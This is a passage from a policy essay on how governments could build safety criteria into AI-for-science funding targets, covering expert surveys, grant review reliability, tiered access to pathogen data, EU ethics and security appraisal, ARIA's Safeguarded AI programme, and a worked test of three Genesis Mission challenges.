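| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The exact order means little with so few raters. If one more expert had given the weapons tests a 2 for importance, they would have fallen from second place to 14th. The broader pattern is more believable. The experts agreed most about testing and monitoring, and less about how to build safety mechanisms. But people may overrate the subjects they study, and nobody can check for this because the survey was anonymous.

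The experts also thought some security work was important but too hard to do with $10 million. For example, controlling access to AI systems scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. A government can more easily pay for such work than a small charity can.

A low score counts against an option more when scores are multiplied than when they are averaged. If the officials in the earlier example had multiplied their four scores, B's result would have been almost three times A's. But a large enough benefit could still make up for any safety score above zero.

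Even this survey had no criterion for harm that the research itself might cause. One respondent worried that forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would also help developers build more dangerous systems, cancelling out the safety benefit. Respondents could raise such concerns only in the comments, which did not affect the ranking.

### How well do people and AI judge proposals?

Individual reviewers are unreliable. In a 2018 experiment by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Their ratings of the same application were no more alike than their ratings of different applications. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the reviewers might have agreed more if the set had included some bad applications.

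Review panels can judge scientific value to some degree. In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 grants from the same agency and found that projects with better review scores later produced more publications, citations and patents. So a panel can be useful on average even if it often misjudges individual proposals.

AI has shown some promise at predicting research results. In a 2025 study led by Jiaxin Wen, a specially trained language model picked the more successful of two ideas in language research 64% of the time, compared with 49% for human experts. General-purpose models did no better than guessing on the study's full set of questions, though models have improved considerably since.

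Song and colleagues also asked ChatGPT for research priorities on pandemics. Its list resembled the experts' list, with vaccines at the top and better surveillance in third place. The resemblance is weak confirmation of the experts' priorities, because the model had learned from the same kind of public-health writing that the experts read. ChatGPT's list also left out laboratory accidents and misuse. The International Science Council warns that AI reviews of research may be conservative and repeat old biases. Such a review could therefore miss a danger that experts habitually overlook.

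Judgements of danger are harder to test, but part of one forecast could be checked early. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests suggested that a model had done so by April 2025, at least five years earlier. The experts' estimates of the epidemic risk may still be right.

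Nobody has run a similar test on research proposals. It would require a set of old proposals whose harmful results are now known. Funders could start to build that set from accident reports and papers that researchers decided not to publish, if they kept those records with the original applications.

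## How could safety criteria be built into the choice of targets?

Officials could apply safety criteria at five points: when they choose a field, word a target, decide who may use its data and models, review projects, and decide whether to stop the work. Governments already do some of this, mostly when they review projects. Checking the wording of targets would probably improve safety the most, because it takes little effort and happens before anyone has hired staff or collected data.

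### Choosing the field

A criterion at this level rules out a whole purpose or method. The EU limits Horizon Europe to civil research and also refuses to fund some work on human embryos and anything that every member state prohibits, according to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026).

Rules that make some research ineligible are easy to apply, and scientists know in advance what is excluded. Their effect is hard to measure, since few people write proposals they know are ineligible. They suit work that no safeguard would make acceptable, such as creating mirror bacteria, but not biology in general, because a ban broad enough to stop all dangerous work would also stop vaccine research.

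### Wording the target

Horizon Europe comes close to having a safety criterion for targets, because officials can flag a research topic as "security sensitive" before anybody applies. In *Security Appraisal*, a European Commission presentation for applicants, Misiak (2026) explains that all projects under a flagged topic go straight to a security review by the Commission and national experts. Applicants must also explain how they will handle security problems. Most topics in the programme's civil security section have the flag. For some space topics, the EU also restricts who may take part, according to HaDEA's *Measures concerning security sensitive or classified content*.

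It is unclear how much the flag prevents misuse. Misiak describes the review as a way to stop criminals and terrorists from exploiting research results. But the European Commission's *Security Appraisal Procedure* (2025), a presentation from about three months earlier, limits the review to protecting classified information and explicitly excludes dual-use. If the review is that narrow, a flagged project could produce a dangerous biological model without breaking any rule, as long as the model contained nothing classified. Neither presentation gives the number of projects that reviewers changed or refused.

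Officials can also rewrite a target instead of only flagging it, much as DARPA used its scoring rules to steer the AI Cyber Challenge towards defence. For example, they could change a draft target from "predict how any virus will evolve" to "predict which flu strains next year's vaccine should cover". The new version keeps much of the health benefit and gives researchers less reason to study how a rare virus could become contagious.

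### Controlling data and models

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting new pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn | Who would get access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | Everyone |
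| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life | Registered users, with activity logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive in the environment or evade tests | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, and resist immunity or drugs | Users with approval for a specific purpose, inside a secure system |
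| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more contagious, more harmful or better at escaping immunity than natural strains | Users who pass screening in advance, inside a secure system |

The idea has wide support, although the detailed scheme comes from a small group. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) report in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* that more than 100 researchers endorsed an appeal to prevent harmful uses of biological AI. The researchers endorsed it after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where geneticists agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. The appeal supported data controls in general, not these five levels.

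Some evidence suggests that such controls would work. The developers of ESM3 left viral proteins out of its training data, and the model did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. The developers of Evo 2 left out viruses that infect complex life, and the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then fine-tuned Evo 2 on human viruses. It became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

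The last experiment shows that anyone with the right data can partly undo a developer's precautions. This is a good reason to control the data themselves, but the proposal covers only new data, and much viral data is already public. The proposal is also based on the assumption that data from experiments on what viruses do are more dangerous than genetic sequences. Some models already predict how well a virus will reproduce from sequences alone, so the highest levels may cover the wrong data. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* adds that some experts doubt that leaving pathogen data out of training limits dangerous abilities much, and that the World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for responding to epidemics.

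For levels 3 and 4, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments. Researchers send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff check the results before anything leaves. OpenSAFELY already lets researchers study English health records this way, but nobody has shown that the method works for training large AI models. Any model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside the environment. The operators could also plant fake sequences that no legitimate project would need and set an alarm to go off if anyone downloaded one.

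The Genesis Mission's shared platform could become such an environment. *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* argues that the US national laboratories are well placed to train models on sensitive data because they have supercomputers, secure systems and wet laboratories in the same institutions. The controls might also help ordinary research. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* points out that biologists struggle with inconsistent and poorly labelled data. Sorting the data for the controls would require standardising them.

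Models need separate rules. A chatbot can refuse to help with a weapon, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that biological models cannot recognise a user's intent or refuse a request, so whoever runs the model has to provide the safeguards. *Know your scientist* proposes an approach based on the identity checks that banks must carry out to prevent money laundering. Universities would vouch for users, software would screen the model's output, and the provider would watch for suspicious patterns over time. Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello's proposal for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, summarised in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), would make access stricter for riskier tools. There is little evidence yet of how many attackers these proposals would stop or how many honest scientists they would inconvenience.

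### Reviewing projects

The EU has long reviewed the ethics of funding proposals. Applicants fill in a checklist, which now covers the potential misuse of results. Ethics experts then screen the proposals that the EU is likely to fund and examine serious or complex cases in more depth. They can clear a project, attach conditions or, after a second assessment, refuse clearance, in which case the EU cannot fund it.

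*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) analyses 8,482 proposals from the previous EU programme. Ethics experts attached conditions to 58% of them. In those proposals, applicants had listed about 8,000 ethical issues and the experts found about 18,300.

The gap is partly due to how the researchers chose their sample. They compared the lists only for proposals that received conditions, which left out those whose applicants had already dealt with every issue. Most of the issues concerned human participants, personal data, work outside the EU, and health and safety, so the study provides little evidence about whether experts are good at spotting potential weapons. But it is a strong argument against relying on scientists to assess their own work. It also raises a concern about the data levels, because Bloomfield and colleagues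 would let the lead scientist make the initial classification, though their plan includes a check by a committee.

The review usually changes how a project runs and very rarely stops it. For individual fellowships, researchers could meet more than 99% of the conditions after signing the grant agreement. The Commission has since simplified the process to concentrate on serious cases. By January 2025, it had cleared about 91% of assessed Horizon Europe projects without conditions, compared with 44% under the previous programme. This saves scientists a lot of paperwork, but reviewers may also miss more. Nobody can tell whether they do, because the Commission does not monitor the quality of the appraisals.

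The security review is stricter on paper. Reviewers can require a team to limit who sees certain results or to appoint a security officer, and they can have some results classified. These demands become part of the grant contract. Reviewers can also reject a proposal as too sensitive to fund.

### Deciding when to stop

A review at the start cannot catch a danger that appears later, as Anthropic's work on codes showed. The EU can end a project at any time if the project breaks the security rules, and researchers must report substantial new ethical issues. According to the European Commission's *Research Security*, the Commission can also object, in justified cases, when a team wants to transfer ownership of its results.

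These powers depend on somebody noticing the problem and being willing to report it. A researcher who expects to lose a grant by reporting a dangerous result has a reason to keep quiet. Agreeing on specific warning signs in advance would help. For example, a team building a model of cells could promise to pause if the model began to predict which mutations help a virus escape immunity, and the funder could promise to keep paying salaries during the pause.

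Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has shown that a funder can stop quickly, though it did so for a different reason. In 2025, it was about to close applications for a phase of its Safeguarded AI programme in which a team would have developed specialised AI. The programme's director now expected ordinary AI progress to supply most of the same abilities soon, and thought the agency would probably choose no team. A colleague suggested stopping the phase immediately, and they did (ARIA, 2025). Stopping was fairly easy because nobody had received the money yet.

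### Favouring protective technologies

Criteria that only exclude or restrict work do not produce better defences. Differential technology development is the idea that governments should try to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He did not think governments could block a dangerous technology forever, but the order in which technologies arrive matters even if they all arrive eventually.

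Suppose AI tools that can design dangerous viruses arrive in 2030, and vaccines that work against whole virus families arrive in 2034. The world would be exposed for four years. If extra funding brings the vaccines forward by two years and access controls delay the spread of the tools by one, the gap shrinks to one year.

In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea into a principle for research funders. They wanted funders to consider how technologies affect one another's risks, instead of judging each separately. Some technologies make a risky one safer, such as tools that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Others defend against its effects, such as systems that detect outbreaks. A safer technology can also replace a riskier one, as when mRNA vaccines replace vaccines that require growing large amounts of live virus.

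The principle is harder to test than to follow, because funders have to guess which technologies will be protective and cannot observe when a technology would have arrived without their money.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has £59 million and is due to end in 2027, is one of the clearest attempts to build safety criteria into the choice of targets. It supports formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise description of how it should behave. For instance, engineers could prove that a program never lets one user read another user's files. Such proofs are slow to write by hand, so ARIA is building free tools that would let large numbers of AI agents write them. A simple program can then check each proof, so nobody has to trust the agents.

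A proof covers only the requirements that engineers write down. If they forget to state that deleted files must also stay private, a proven system may still leak them. To address this problem, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the programme's updated plan, includes funding for research on how people can write and check these requirements.

As well as improving software, ARIA originally hoped to build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that would check the AI's outputs against safety requirements. By 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also concedes that progress had disproved the programme's assumption that developers might not make risky dual-use AI openly available. The agency moved £18 million into the tools and now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting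 with cybersecurity. It has funded eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android phones.

It is too early to know whether these projects will make anyone safer. But the change of plan is informative, because when AI progress is fast, it is risky to rely on a defence that works only if everyone adopts it. Verified software, by contrast, can benefit a hospital even if no other country agrees to anything.

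The biological threat challenge on the Department of Energy's July list is another example. AI would combine genetic, clinical and environmental data and guide the automatic sequencing of environmental samples to spot unfamiliar pathogens. It would also help screen DNA orders. But the challenge has no numerical targets or deadline, so officials could meet it without detecting outbreaks much earlier.

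### Does defensive work help attackers?

Research meant to protect people can sometimes create new dangers, so a protective purpose should not exempt a target from safety criteria. DEEP VZN was supposed to prevent pandemics, but researchers would have had to collect dangerous viruses to do it. The Genesis challenge has similar problems. A screening system may need examples of disguised pathogens to recognise them, and a model that can work out how an unfamiliar virus behaves could also help somebody design one.

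A good way to judge defensive work is to ask what an attacker could do with a copy of it. An attacker who knows that a city sequences its sewage still cannot easily hide a virus that infects thousands of people. Similarly, a mathematical proof that a program is secure still holds after an attacker reads it. Governments can fund and publish this kind of work with little worry.

An attacker with a copy of a DNA screening program can keep altering an order until the program accepts it, so the company that receives the orders should run the program itself, keep the most sensitive parts secret and limit repeated attempts. A tool that finds flaws in software favours defenders if they can use it first and install fixes quickly, which large companies usually can but small hospitals often can't.

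Funders can give defenders a head start. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* proposes priorities that include privileged access for defenders to the most capable models, AI for monitoring pathogens, and faster testing of new protective technologies. Some defensive projects will still help attackers more than defenders. If a project had to create a more contagious virus to design a vaccine against it, it would do the hardest part of an attacker's work and leave defenders with years of work still to do.

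### Testing three Genesis challenges

The following test is an illustration, and no government uses it. Officials would go through five steps for each target:

1. Field: drop the target if its purpose is something that no safeguard would make acceptable.
2. Wording: look for a narrower version that keeps most of the benefit and removes the most dangerous uses.
3. Access: decide who may use the data, models and equipment before anyone creates them.
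4. Projects: decide which proposals need review by specialists.
5. Stopping: name the results that would make a team pause, and the people it must tell.

Benefits count in the second step, when officials compare different wordings, but they cannot make up for a failure in another step. In the earlier scoring example, the virus model won because its benefits did make up for a failure. The results below are judgements based on the July descriptions.

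| Step | Water prediction | Biotechnology (predicting living systems) | Quantum algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Wording | Keep | Leave out pathogens | Name the scientific uses |
| Access | Open | Open for harmless organisms, secure system for the rest | Open, except for results that weaken codes |
| Projects | Ordinary review | Specialists review general design models and remote laboratories | A cryptographer checks new algorithms before publication |
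| Pause if | A forecast reveals confidential details of dams or power plants | A model predicts how to make a pathogen more dangerous | An algorithm weakens a code in use |
| Result | Proceed | Reword, with some work under restricted access | Reword slightly and add a rule on disclosure |

Water prediction passes the test easily, because its forecasts would benefit almost everyone and carry very little danger. The test should not put a target like this through months of review.

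The biotechnology challenge needs the most work. Officials want to predict the behaviour of living things, from genes up to whole organisms, using remotely operated laboratories and data from five departments and agencies. If they succeed, they expect ambitious goals to become "a matter of direction and intent, not technical feasibility". That would help doctors, but it would also remove the technical difficulty that stops most people with bad intentions.

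Officials could reword the target as "predict how crops, industrial microbes and human cells respond to genetic changes" and leave out pathogens that infect people, animals or plants. The results with Evo 2 suggest that this would make the models noticeably worse at designing viruses. Some risk would remain, because a model of human cells might still help someone find a toxin, and a skilled user could add public data on viruses.

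The change would also deprive scientists who study infections of a useful tool, but they could do that work under the biological threat challenge, with the data in a secure system. The July challenge on industrial biology would need less rewording, because its products are mainly fuels, chemicals and minerals.

For quantum algorithms, officials could name the uses they already list, such as chemistry, materials and fusion, and exclude attacks on codes in use. But an algorithm that speeds up a chemistry problem might also break a code, so the disclosure rule matters more than the wording of the target. Under it, a team that found such an algorithm would tell NIST and the designers of the affected code before publishing, as Anthropic did with HAWK's designers. The rule would make some chemists wait for a harmless algorithm while a cryptographer checked it.

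### Could the test do more harm than good?

Published risk ratings could show attackers where to look. A broad rating would help them very little, since anyone planning a biological attack already knows that biology can be dangerous. The detailed reasons behind a rating are riskier to publish, because a statement like "This model could help a particular virus escape a particular vaccine" is close to a research plan. But the NSA's warning about codes shows that even a vague statement can reveal that there is something to find.

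Officials could publish the test, the result and the conditions for each target, and keep the technical reasons secret. But secrecy makes it harder to notice bad reviewers. The people who understand a risky field best usually work in it, and they may go easy on their colleagues, like the contractors in the cancer virus programme who reviewed one another's contracts. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly criticise the National Institutes of Health for both funding research and writing many of the rules for it. They want a neutral body whose members don't fund scientists and aren't hostile to them.

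Reviewers can also be biased towards finding danger. Several of Bloomfield's co-authors have received money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on biosecurity risks. That doesn't make them wrong, but a panel of only people who study catastrophes might reject too much. A mixed panel, with a second body that can see the secret reasons and hear appeals, would reduce both problems.

Delay is the most serious drawback of safety review. If a drug discovery programme would eventually save ten lives a day, a review that delays it by 30 days would lead to 300 deaths that the programme could have prevented. Some existing reviews take longer. Bloomfield and colleagues report that scientists can wait months for access to genetic data from the National Institutes of Health, and that a refusal is difficult or impossible to appeal.

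A review delays work only if somebody is waiting for it. The Department of Energy published its first list on 12 February and invited applications on 17 March, so it had 33 days to check the wording without delaying any project. For later steps, officials could set a deadline and release low-risk work automatically if reviewers missed it. Bloomfield and colleagues want to lift data restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a major outbreak. Officials would need to prepare that exemption in advance, because a committee that meets monthly would act too slowly when cases double every few days.

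A stricter test could also achieve little if companies or other countries do the work anyway. This concern is partly justified. ARIA changed its plans because risky AI was spreading regardless of what Britain did, and an American pause on code-breaking may give Chinese laboratories time to catch up. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* by Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) raises the possibility that work combining federal models or data with experiments in a company's own laboratory is entirely outside federal oversight.

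The objection is weaker when the government supplies something that others lack. Biological data are expensive to produce, so a company or foreign laboratory may not be able to replace a large public dataset quickly. If rivals could replace it quickly, the public project would also add less benefit, and the government might do better to spend the money on defences. *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that outsiders cannot easily judge models trained on private or state-controlled data, so a government cannot be certain what rivals already have. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their controls will work in the long run only if every country with major biology laboratories adopts similar ones.

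### Who could run the test?

In the United States, the secretary of energy could start without a new law. The president's order gives the secretary wide discretion over the list and requires a yearly review. The department could make the test part of that review and write the access and stopping conditions into its grants. The White House science office could ask other agencies to do the same for their challenges. Sokhansanj and Arnold caution that an executive order cannot create new legal powers or funding, so this approach would reach only work that the government pays for or hosts.

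The department would also be judging its own targets, which it wants to succeed. Congress could solve this by creating an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, whose rules would apply to private laboratories as well as public ones. If Congress did not act, the National Institutes of Health could write a first version of the rules for the scientists it funds. The board would cover only data on pathogens, so another body would have to check quantum algorithms. NIST would be a better choice than the NSA, which has an interest in keeping some weaknesses secret so that it can use them.

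Britain would need less change, because ministers and UKRI choose the missions and could add a safety criterion. The Government Office for Science already advises on the choice, and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, could help judge the risks. In the EU, the Commission could flag its AI-in-science topics as security sensitive under existing Horizon Europe law, though it would first have to settle whether the security review covers dual use.

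The work would be manageable. If three specialists each spent two days on every one of the roughly 99 focus areas in the first Genesis call, they would need about 600 working days in total, or less than three person-years. By the earlier estimate, applicants spent about 450 person-years on their proposals for the same call.
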